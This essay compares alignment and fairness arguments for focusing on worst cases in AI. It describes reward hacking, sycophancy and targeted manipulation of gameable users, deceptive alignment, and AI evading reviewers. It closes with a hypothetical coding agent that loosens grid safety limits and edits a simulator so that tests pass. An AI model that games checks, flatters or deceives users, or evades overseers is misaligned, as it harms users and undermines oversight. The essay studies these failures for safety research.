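# Optimization pressure and structural disadvantage as reasons to focus on worst cases

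## Two reasons to study the worst case

Most reports on an artificial intelligence (AI) system give an average, such as the share of questions it answers correctly or the share of users who like it. Some researchers instead ask how the system does at its worst, for two main reasons that come from different fields. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, argue that training pushes a system towards whatever scores highly, and that some rare kinds of bad behaviour score very highly. Fairness researchers, who study how systems treat different groups of people, argue that failures mostly affect groups that institutions already serve badly, so a good average can hide an injustice. Both conclude that worst cases deserve attention, but they mean different cases, and a finding that supports one argument is often irrelevant to the other.

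### A chatbot trained on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such a model. Its developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. Then they have it respond to prompts, rate the responses, and adjust the model to make the kinds of responses that rated well more likely. The rating combines several signals, including whether a response is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT's users.

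The updated model flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28, three days after the rollout finished. The company had tested it beforehand. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company looks at how they react. A few expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it on the strength of the users' reactions. (The company suspects that several changes acted together, so the episode is not a clean test of training on approval.)

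The A/B test shows that people are pleased with the chatbot on average, but that is not a sound defence of a chatbot like this one. OpenAI wanted a chatbot that helps people, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks measure something a little different. They are a *proxy*, a measurable score that developers optimize in place of what people want. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy in a way that fails the purpose it stands for. An *optimizer* is any process that searches among options for the one that scores highest, such as a training algorithm or a software agent that compares plans before it acts.

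*Optimization pressure* is how hard the process searches. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it precisely in two settings. In best-of-N selection, a program draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, so N measures the pressure. In training, the pressure is a number β that sets how strongly the algorithm tilts the model towards high-scoring answers and away from its starting point.

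The *average case* is how a system performs across all its users and questions, weighted by how often each comes up. The *worst case* is the failure or outcome by which people judge a system when they set averages aside. This definition doesn't specify whether to rank answers, users, or groups of users. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly for most users but 70% for a group that makes up 5% of them. Its average accuracy is just under 94%, and nobody could tell from that figure that the group exists.

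One objection to the defence is that training will find the rare answers that win approval by doing harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on the approval of simulated users. In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use. Only 2% of them were *gameable*, meaning the chatbot could win their approval with a harmful answer. After training, the model encouraged the harmful behaviour in those users but gave the others appropriate advice, so an average over all users would barely have changed.

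The other objection is that the chatbot's failures will fall on people whom institutions already serve badly. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models of that year multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short description of the user. On a test built around common misconceptions, all three were less accurate when the description was of someone with little education or of a non-native English speaker. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time for users described as both, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. The descriptions were mostly artificial, and on a second test, of science questions, GPT-4's losses in accuracy were not statistically significant.

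### The arguments, premise by premise

Written out for the chatbot, the argument from optimization pressure runs as follows.

1. (Empirical) Training searches among possible answers for those that score highest on a proxy, here the approval of users.
2. (Empirical) Some harmful answers score higher on that proxy than the harmless alternatives do.
3. (Empirical, and partly mathematical) A strong enough search makes such answers common, or common with the users on whom they work, even if they were very rare before it began.
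4. (Moral) Some of these harms are so serious that good answers elsewhere do not make up for them.

Developers should therefore judge the chatbot by the worst answers that the search can reach, even if such harmful answers were rare before training.

The third premise sounds the least plausible, but the mathematics in Shapira and colleagues' paper makes it easy to check. In their idealized model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and every harmful answer scores the same amount Δ above every harmless one, training multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by e^(βΔ). When βΔ reaches 7, slightly more than half of the answers are harmful. If the harmful answers had instead scored lower by the same amount, the same training would have cut them to about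 one in a million. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise.

Forbidding the harmful answers works where designers can list them. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on why such prohibitions fail, contrasts tic-tac-toe, where a designer can inspect every square, with real-world domains too rich for anyone to describe every option close to a forbidden one. Conversation is clearly one of these rich domains.

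The argument from structural disadvantage needs two more terms. *Structural injustice*, an idea that the political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed, is unjust disadvantage that institutions and ordinary practices produce together, without needing a wrongdoer. *Structural disadvantage* is the position of a group that structural injustice leaves with fewer options and less protection. The argument then runs:

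1. (Empirical) The chatbot fails some groups of users more often, or more badly, than others.
2. (Empirical) Institutions and ordinary practices have already left many of those groups with fewer options and less protection, so a failure costs them more.
3. (Moral) That position is unjust, whether or not anybody intended it.
4. (Moral) People who build and run a system ought not to deepen an unjust disadvantage, and benefits to better-placed users do not cancel the wrong.

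Conclusion: a good average does not justify the chatbot, and developers should judge it by how it serves the disadvantaged groups.

The two arguments face different objections. Hardly anyone will dispute that some harms are too serious to be offset by good average performance, so critics of the optimization argument will mostly dispute its facts. But someone could accept every fact in the disadvantage argument and still reject it. For example, a person who thinks only the total benefit matters could agree that a chatbot gives immigrants worse answers but prefer it to a rival that helps fewer people overall.

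The optimization argument also doesn't depend on social groups. Williams and colleagues' gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and people in any social position can be either. If poverty or isolation turned out to make people easier to game, the two arguments would apply to the same users, but that would be a separate finding.

### Two senses of "edge case"

Both kinds of researcher talk about "edge cases", a phrase that causes some confusion. *Edge Cases* (Caulfield, 2022), a chapter for teachers of technical communication, uses it for rare conditions outside a product's expected use in which the product should still work. According to Caulfield, engineers look at peak stresses, such as extreme weather or a surge in network demand, while designers who study how people use a product look at unusual users, including people with disabilities and people unfamiliar with the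 technology, language or culture.

In alignment, an edge case is an extreme option that a search reaches. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky named the problem after the tendency of the highest-scoring option to lie at a strange extreme of the possible options. Someone picking at random would almost never choose that option, but an optimizer does not pick at random, so how often the option turned up before the search is a poor guide to how often it will turn up afterwards.

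In fairness research, an edge case is a person whom designers treat as unusual. Afsaneh Rigot has documented how police and others use dating and messaging apps against queer people in the Middle East and North Africa. In the Belfer Center's *Don't Call Us Edge Cases* (2022), Rigot recalls a technologist using the phrase in 2016 to explain that companies would regard these abuses as outliers that do not affect the general public. Rigot objects that the label itself determines how much priority these people get, and proposes starting the design process with them.

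Here the cases may not actually be rare. People who write English as a second language are an edge-case audience by Caulfield's definition, but there are a great many of them, and they look unusual only next to the user the designers had in mind. Better statistics would correct that mistake, whereas an accurate count of today's harmful answers would still mislead a developer about how further training will affect them.

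### A tendency, with exceptions

Alignment work tends to study the worst case because of optimization, and fairness work because of disadvantage, but this is only a tendency. Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, lists several reasons for pessimism in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. One is that something is optimizing against the people in charge, as when a misaligned AI looks for a harmful plan that its human reviewers will miss. Another comes from cryptography, where a method that protects a message when someone is always listening will also work when nobody is. A researcher may also work on surprisingly bad scenarios because effort makes the most difference there, or try to prevent a hundred failures that are each unlikely because a good outcome depends on avoiding them all.

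Shlegeris also warns against treating training as a search for dangerous models. If a few dangerous models could get through training but score no better than safe ones, the chance of ending up with one depends on how common they are. A low *base rate*, meaning how often a failure occurs before any search or selection favours it, then does offer protection. The argument from optimization pressure applies only to failures that the score rewards.

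In fairness research, some methods protect the worst-served group regardless of how it came to be in that position. For example, group distributionally robust optimization trains a model by repeatedly shifting weight to whichever group currently has the highest error. It is a version of *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person or group does best. If lawyers had the highest error, the method would focus on them, even though an argument from structural disadvantage would give less reason to do so, or none.

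Optimization pressure may also help cause some of the disparities that fairness research finds. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that human raters with little expertise reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and that training on these ratings teaches models to give less accurate answers to less educated users.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Whether approval rewards harmful answers seems to depend a good deal on who does the rating and what they think the task is. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgments between pairs of chatbot responses. The share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and people often favoured agreement where the user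 was right. When the user made a false moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in one collection and slightly below zero in another.

Small averages like these can still hide strong preferences on particular questions. Shapira and colleagues tested several reward models, which score answers, on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The models scored agreeing with the error above correcting it on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then increased optimization pressure through best-of-N selection. As the formula predicts, agreement rose on the questions where it scored higher and fell on the rest.

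Experiments like these, mathematical models, and training runs like that of Williams and colleagues test whether a search amplifies what the proxy rewards. Records of real use can show how often potentially harmful conversations occur and how users rate them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI classifier on 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with a moderate or severe potential of this kind, which supports the premise about approval. But when the researchers selected answers with one of the preference models that developers use in training, the rate of such answers neither rose nor fell by much. The optimization argument requires both that users like harmful answers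 and that training makes those answers more common, and the first can be true of a particular training process without the second.

Audits are the natural way to test whether a system fails some groups more than others. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used real requests for writing help instead of the invented descriptions of users that earlier evidence relied on. They rewrote the requests into 190,911 versions that varied in English fluency and gave them to 34 models with publicly available weights. The quality of the answers differed substantially between the least and the most fluent versions. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetoric of the requests but did not copy misspellings.

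An audit cannot establish whether the badly served group was already disadvantaged, or why. Answering those questions takes history, social science and research into how developers build their systems. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces such gaps to training data that over-represents native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. The mirroring that Zhou and colleagues found points to a more mechanical cause, which may operate alongside the first. Either way, the user gets a worse answer. Whether the developer has done that user an injustice is a moral question that audits and training experiments cannot answer.

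## The argument from optimization pressure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI alignment, worked out the core of the argument years before anyone trained ChatGPT on thumbs-up clicks. He considered a planning agent, a program that generates possible actions, predicts the result of each, and carries out the one with the highest score. He asked what happens when the agent's programmers forbid the top-scoring plan because they dislike it.

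### One ban after another

In the main example of *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the agent's score is human happiness, measured in people's brains. At first the agent organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Its programmers are pleased and give it more computing power, which lets it think of more options. One of these, giving people heroin, scores higher than any other. The programmers are in a favorable position, since they can read the plan before the agent acts on it and can still edit the score. They subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the agent administers heroin.

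The agent's next plan uses cocaine. The programmers penalize every drug on the official list of prohibited substances, and the agent plans research into a new drug that isn't on the list. They write a broader rule that forbids the agent to give anyone a psychoactive drug by force. The agent then plans to build a separate machine to do it. They forbid that too, and it plans to pay humans to do it. The programmers extend the rule to involuntary drugging by anybody, with an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. The agent plans an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin by choice. They penalize persuasion as well, and the agent goes back to the garbage.

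It stays there until it can stop anyone from editing its score. Then it discovers that it can do without outside drugs by altering people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates and looking after the twitching bodies.

A made-up example shows why the first ban leads to cocaine and not back to taking out the garbage. Suppose that taking out the garbage scores 10, cocaine 85 and heroin 90. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin to −10, which leaves cocaine at the top. Both drugs scored well before the ban because they produce brain states that the score counts as happiness. Yudkowsky claims that, in general, the new winner will tend to resemble the old one, with the smallest change that takes it outside the wording of the ban.

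The bans also appear to work. When programmers test the agent after a patch, it may behave well only because it can't yet think of the next bad plan. Yudkowsky therefore worries that a company under commercial pressure to make today's system behave has little reason to find out what a more capable system would do with the same score.

People respond to laws in a similar way. After a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often move to one that barely complies. A computer program did the same in the early 1980s, when Douglas Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko's design used warships as the tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones. In 1982 the organizers changed the rules to make swapping slower. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes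 than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility. Language models can also adapt to rule changes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extended training to 100 rounds of patching and found that exploits in simulated patent and credit-card rules kept their mechanism but changed to fit the wording of the patches.

### What the argument assumes

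Yudkowsky expects this pattern only under three conditions:

1. Some process searches for options that score well, so that when designers block one option the process can come upon a similar one.
2. The domain is rich, meaning that the options close to the forbidden one are too many and too complicated for anyone to be sure of having described them all.
3. Nobody has an exact definition of what people want in that domain.

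Tic-tac-toe has too few possible moves for a program to get round a ban on one of them. Suppose that designers penalize a program for playing in the centre. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of a side on two. The designers can inspect all eight remaining squares and confirm that none can replace the centre, so the program may play worse. Theorems by Skalse and colleagues, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, have a similar contrast. Under mild conditions, a useful proxy that no optimizer can hack always exists for a finite set of behaviours, but not for sufficiently large sets.

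The argument depends heavily on the claim that nobody can write down what people value, because more search helps a program whose score is correct. Nobody can list all the good positions in chess, but a chess program has an exact definition of checkmate. A weak program that keeps making bad queen moves to the right edge of the board might well make them to the left edge if its programmers forbade the right. More search would fix that program, but it made the happiness agent worse. Yudkowsky defends the claim about values with the example of "poisonous", a short word for a set of molecules that has no simple boundary. "Make people happy, but not in a bad way" also sounds simple, because a human listener fills in the rest. A program that could fill in the rest would already contain a full description of what people value, and its programmers could have used that as the score. Yudkowsky advises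 letting an AI choose only among kinds of plan that people have approved, instead of everything except what they have banned.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, asks whether a system could learn the purpose of a patch. His example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one, and so on. A person would have understood after the first vase. Armstrong points out that even the ban on white vases requires some learning, since the robot has to apply it in every room and every kind of light, and he asks how much further the learning could go. Ideally, a system would infer quite different prohibitions from its patches, such as one on imprisoning small children. The idea looks more practical now than when he proposed it, because a current language model told not to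 break white vases would very probably spare blue ones too.

But a system can understand a patch without acting on its purpose. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk he gave as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2017) separates what a system knows about the world from what it maximizes. The system may learn a great deal about human wishes and use all of that knowledge to raise a score that leaves those wishes out. A false belief about the world tends to lower the score, so the system has an incentive to correct it. It has no such incentive to correct a mistaken objective, because it measures success by that objective. Armstrong's proposal therefore works only if the purpose the system infers becomes part of the score and stays accurate for plans unlike any in the patches. Armstrong also saw a risk that the system might learn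 to manipulate the person who writes the patches.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training models on human feedback, made a more basic objection in the comments on the essay. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximize a goal and then rule out bad solutions with penalties, because that approach looks "totally doomed". In his view, a design with this problem will have many others, so the argument mostly counts against designs that sensible people would not pursue. Yudkowsky suggested that they really disagreed about whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich set of options. He expected that they would, including "approval agents", a design Christiano preferred, in which a system takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly.

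Each of them has since proved partly right. Chatbot developers train on scores that models learn from large numbers of human judgments, rather than on a written goal and a list of penalties, and those scores cover far more than any list could. But the training still pushes towards a high score, and OpenAI's thumbs-up signal was the kind of rough proxy that Christiano called unpromising. His objection rules out most of the systems to which the happiness story would literally apply, but it is much less reassuring about a system that developers optimize against a learned score.

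### Why the highest-scoring option is often strange

The happiness agent's plans also grow more bizarre, which is an example of edge instantiation. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gives a general reason for this. If a score depends on only some of the variables in a situation, optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values.

Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which a system could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky answered that the highest-scoring outcome would be a universe full of molecule-sized smiley faces. A quantity of matter M makes M/s faces of size s, so smaller faces allow a higher count. Since each face counts the same whatever its size, a search for the highest score makes the faces as small as possible.

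This is hard to fix by asking for less. Suppose an agent has to fill a cauldron, and its score rises with the amount of water. It floods the building, because 4,000 buckets score higher than four. Its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, so it builds other agents to move the water. The designers then change the score to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so extra water adds nothing. An agent that maximizes its expected score will still prefer a 99.99% chance of success to a 99.9% chance, so it may build helpers that repeatedly refill the cauldron in case it leaks.

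The designers could also tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. Yudkowsky objects that flooding the building also passes that test, and that some other step in the agent's reasoning might favour it, such as a search for plans that use little disk space. This objection is weaker than the others because it shows only that a flood is possible. The chance of one depends on how the agent generates its plans, and many methods would seldom produce a flood. Yudkowsky presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis about advanced systems, and he thinks it is solvable, though not by any simple patch.

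Optimization can select an option even if options like it are extremely rare. *Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) illustrates this with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one draw in 30,000 exceeds 4. The largest of 1,000 draws exceeds 4 about 3% of the time, the largest of 100,000 about 96% of the time, and the largest of a million practically always.

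His other example concerns small errors in the target. If you draw ten numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it will be close to 0 about as often as it is close to 1. If you draw 10,000, the one you keep will almost certainly be close to 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. If the target were 0.501 instead, it would almost certainly be close to 0. The small change in the target hardly affects the result of a weak search but reverses the result of a strong one. So a proxy that has done well under light optimization may still do badly under heavy optimization.

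### The comparison with computer security

Alignment researchers often say that their field resembles computer security. SmartWater is a liquid that carries a code unique to its owner, who can use it to mark valuables. The security expert Bruce Schneier joked that it would be better to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police. *AI safety mindset*, an essay on Arbital, the online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky published much of this work, recommends that anyone who designs a score think the same way and ask what besides the intended behaviour would earn a high score.

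The two fields also share a logical difficulty. A bridge engineer needs to find one design that stands up, but a cryptographer needs a cipher that defeats every attack an opponent can think of. The failure of all attacks so far is evidence, not proof, that the next one will fail. Similarly, anyone who predicts that an optimizer will choose a certain action because it scores highest is also claiming that every other available action scores lower. Soares adds that an attacker may chain together a dozen flaws that are each harmless in ordinary use. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to find this combination because it would never come up by accident.

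Arbital also says the comparison is limited, because security experts assume that an enemy exists, while alignment researchers hope never to create one. If an AI is already looking for ways around its safeguards, its designers made a mistake earlier, and trying to outwit it would be a poor plan.

A critic commenting on the essay thinks that it mixes two worries. Developers might train a system for X, get a system that pursues X, and regret it because X was the wrong thing to want. Or they might train it for X and get a system that pursues Y, which merely coincided with X during training. The critic considers it reasonable to assume, as the happiness story does, that a maximizer may maximize very well. The critic also agrees that the second problem is real, but doubts that it resembles a security problem. The reply was that a capable system pursuing Y might deliberately pass for one that pursues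 X, so an inspector would need to be as suspicious as a security auditor. The critic also points out that researchers who spend time on flaws only a suspicious mind would see have less time for other work, such as making a safe method affordable enough for anyone to use.

Quintin Pope, who also works on alignment, rejects the comparison for the part of the field that trains AIs to have good values. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers move to the remaining 1%. In Pope's view, a training method that produces good values 99% of the time has nearly solved the problem, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model in small steps during training, does not adapt to defeat the method. Pope accepts that chatbots in public use face adversaries, such as users who try to get round their restrictions, and that a misaligned AI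 would be an adversary too. But an AI that does not exist yet cannot interfere with the training of current ones.

However, a search can select for flaws without any hostility. Garrabrant's normal draws involve no intent, and he says his point covers every kind of optimization. Soares cites an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. The algorithm only varied designs and kept the ones that scored well. It left the capacitor unused and turned the circuit tracks on the board into a radio, which picked up an oscillating signal from the test device and played it back.

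Pope's 99% is more reassuring if it refers to models than if it refers to answers. If 99 of every 100 separately trained models have good values, each model carries a 1% risk, and nothing in the training process increases it. Suppose instead that 99% of one model's answers are harmless when training on a score begins. In the formula that Shapira and colleagues use, with βΔ again at 7, harmful answers that score higher than harmless ones grow from 1% of the total to about 92%. Harmful answers that score the same as harmless ones stay at 1%. Pope's objection therefore holds only for failures that earn no extra score.

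### When it matters that a failure exists, and when it matters how common it is

Buck Shlegeris makes a closely related distinction in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). Suppose that human reviewers check an AI's plans and that their checks have 20 loopholes. If the AI is misaligned and looks for a plan that will get past them, its success depends on whether any loophole exists. Closing 19 of the loopholes achieves very little, because the AI can use the last one.

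Now suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models that training might produce are dangerous, and that they score no better than the safe ones. The risk then depends on the base rate of dangerous models, so eliminating 19 of the 20 cuts it from 2% to about 0.1%.

The second case can still be bad, because dangerous models may not be rare. Hubinger and colleagues argued that more paths lead to deceptive alignment than to reliable alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Shlegeris reads their argument as a claim about proportions. On this reading, if half of the models that training might find were aligned, the chance of a good result would be one half, and a critic should argue about what the proportion is.

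The frequency of a rare failure is difficult to estimate. A tester who samples 10,000 answers and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that examining a model's internals is more promising than sampling. One of his examples is a model that might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No amount of sampling under today's conditions would reveal that failure, and it could become common once the date changed.

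Shlegeris lists several other reasons for assuming the worst and notes that each calls for a different answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested sorting the reasons by asking when people should believe that things will go badly and when they should direct their efforts at worlds where things do. The table combines his answers with her questions.

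| Reason for assuming the worst | Answer to "that is far-fetched" | Phuong's question |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | The action is unusual, but a powerful process selects for actions like it | Will things go badly? |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | The scenario is likely, and we should argue about the proportions | Will things go badly? |
| You want a solution that works in general | Perhaps so, but a method that works here will also work in easier cases | Where should effort go? |
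| Your work makes most difference in bad scenarios | Yes, it is worse than I expect, and work on it is worth more | Where should effort go? |
| Many unlikely problems could each spoil the result | This one probably won't happen, but it is worth ruling out | Where should effort go? |

Ryan Greenblatt contributed a further reason, that people's plans are too optimistic in general.

The argument about where work makes the most difference doesn't always favour focusing on pessimistic scenarios. Shlegeris imagines that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and steepest in the middle. A little extra progress on alignment then raises the chance of success about 25 times as much where that chance is 50% as where it is 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore work on scenarios worse than the one they expect, while someone who thinks it very likely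 should work on better ones.

These distinctions affect how a critic can answer the argument from optimization pressure. Yudkowsky's argument includes a forecast, so facts can refute it. By Shlegeris's account, a critic could show that nothing is selecting for the bad action, that no such action exists, or that it is too hard to find. Evidence that eavesdropping is rare does not refute a cryptographer's method of assuming that someone reads every message, because that assumption is not a forecast.

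### Failures that score well and are within reach

Despite these objections, the argument holds for failures that raise the score and that the search can reach. The search has to reach them because training can reinforce only the answers a model produces. If a model would give a certain answer once in a billion attempts, and training samples ten million answers, there is only about a 1% chance that the answer will come up, however highly it would score. The idealized formula leaves out this limit and raises the probability of every high-scoring answer, sampled or not.

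Experiments support both conditions. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which loophole won depended on both how readily an automated judge accepted it and how often the model produced it. In 5 of the 12 main runs, the winner ranked first on neither measure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates how soon the model discovers a flaw during training from how far it can then exploit it. Discovery ranged from step 68 to step 478.

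A low failure rate at the start of training is still weak evidence that training cannot lead to the failure. According to *SimHack* (2026), a model that seldom hacks its reward before training may discover the exploit and amplify it quickly, and the same starting model can do so much earlier or later depending on settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers sampled. An agent can also reach more failures as it becomes more capable. In Yudkowsky's story, altering people's brains would always have scored higher than taking out the garbage, but at first the agent took out the garbage because it had not yet thought of anything better.

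## What mathematical models of optimization prove

A story like the one about the happiness agent can persuade for the wrong reasons, because the storyteller decides what the agent does next. In a mathematical model, the assumptions are explicit, and anyone can change one and see what follows. In several published models, optimizing a flawed proxy can leave people worse off than not optimizing at all. Whether it does depends on the proxy's flaws and on how hard the process searches.

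### Three answers and a flawed score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) contains the simplest of these models, in which a prompt has only three possible answers. Each answer has a true quality, which is the chance that it is acceptable, and a proxy score, which is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that people happened to reward.

| Answer | Chance before selection | True quality | Proxy score |
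|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The bad answer gets the highest proxy score because it scores 1.0 on the irrelevant feature, while the others score 0.2 and 0.3. But the proxy's correlation with true quality is still 0.88 when answers are weighted by how often they occur, so a developer who checked it on a random sample would probably be satisfied.

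Before any selection, average quality is 0.743. In the limit of very strong training, the model gives only the bad answer, which has quality 0.4. Gans does not work out the effect of best-of-N selection, so the figures below are this reference's own calculation. With n draws, best-of-N selects the bad answer whenever it appears, which has probability 1 − 0.98^n. It selects the mediocre answer only if all n draws are mediocre, which has probability 0.49^n, and the good answer otherwise. Average quality is therefore 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98^n − 0.3 × 0.49^n.

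| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that the bad answer wins | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 19 | 31.9% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Selecting from a few answers helps a great deal because it filters out the mediocre ones. By n = 4 answers, a mediocre one is selected less than 6% of the time, and drawing more mostly gives the bad answer more chances to turn up. From n = 19 onwards, the selected answer is worse on average than one picked at random, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

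More generally, a top-scoring answer with base rate p is selected from n draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This probability approaches 1 as n grows, however small p is, so rarity only delays the failure. It reaches one half when n is about 0.69/p, which is 35 draws for the 2% answer and roughly 700,000 for an answer that comes up once in a million.

The result also depends on a very small difference in score. If the bad answer scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, the good answer would always outscore it, and more draws would always raise quality, towards 0.9. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point with a proxy that exceeds the true reward by a constant. Selecting on this proxy does no harm because it ranks every answer correctly, even though every score is wrong.

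*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts proxy errors by their effects. The kind that can lead to reward hacking is a bad output that scores higher than the best one. If a bad output scores below the best one but above the model's current average, training may stall around it for a while. A score of 0.61 would meet that condition here, since the starting average is 0.552. So an error that is harmless under best-of-N selection could still slow training.

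### A proxy that leaves something out

Gans's proxy rewards something irrelevant, but a proxy can also fail by leaving out things that matter, even if everything it includes is worth having. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy covers only J of them. The person always prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

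If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Leaving attributes out of the proxy need not be disastrous. One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends content. The person cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers find revenue easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so they put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy is highest when those two are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which gives a utility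 of 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would give 20, so the omission loses a bit less than a third of the possible utility.

For optimization to push utility below any level one cares to name, two things must be true:

- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, so its floor must be very low.
- Trade-offs eventually turn bad. If the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means roughly that it does not stretch to infinity.)

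Under some technical conditions, trade-offs turn bad in this way if each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses than the one before. They don't if one unit of well-being can always be exchanged for one unit of revenue and the person values the two equally, because the robot could then trade away well-being forever without changing the person's total utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition on trade-offs is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can optimize completely while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

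When both conditions hold, any algorithm that eventually maximizes the proxy will do the damage, even if it raises utility for a long time first. The theorem doesn't specify how long that period lasts, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a particular system is near the turning point.

The same model offers two solutions. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the robot has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has written down. The second is for the person to update the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't protect against the worst robot the model allows, which might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first update. The best guarantee against such a robot is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that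 the robot does not waste resources. Utility can then rise at every step until the top J + 1 attributes matter equally, provided that updates come often enough and the proxy always covers the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use.

### Why competence is the danger

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) express in bits how much information a designer would have to give a very capable agent to make it safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about, and define a catastrophe by comparing two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants.

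One of these agents also knows nothing about the world, so its behaviour is in effect random. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, would fall over and lie there. It achieves nothing, but the designer keeps whatever they had before. The other agent understands the world perfectly and skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal. It might rearrange everything within reach to raise a score unrelated to human life. The designer does far worse with this agent than with the first. Under this definition, an outcome is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold that the designer sets between these two results.

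A practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective counts power outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent therefore loosens the limits, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A random agent would struggle to get any code change accepted.

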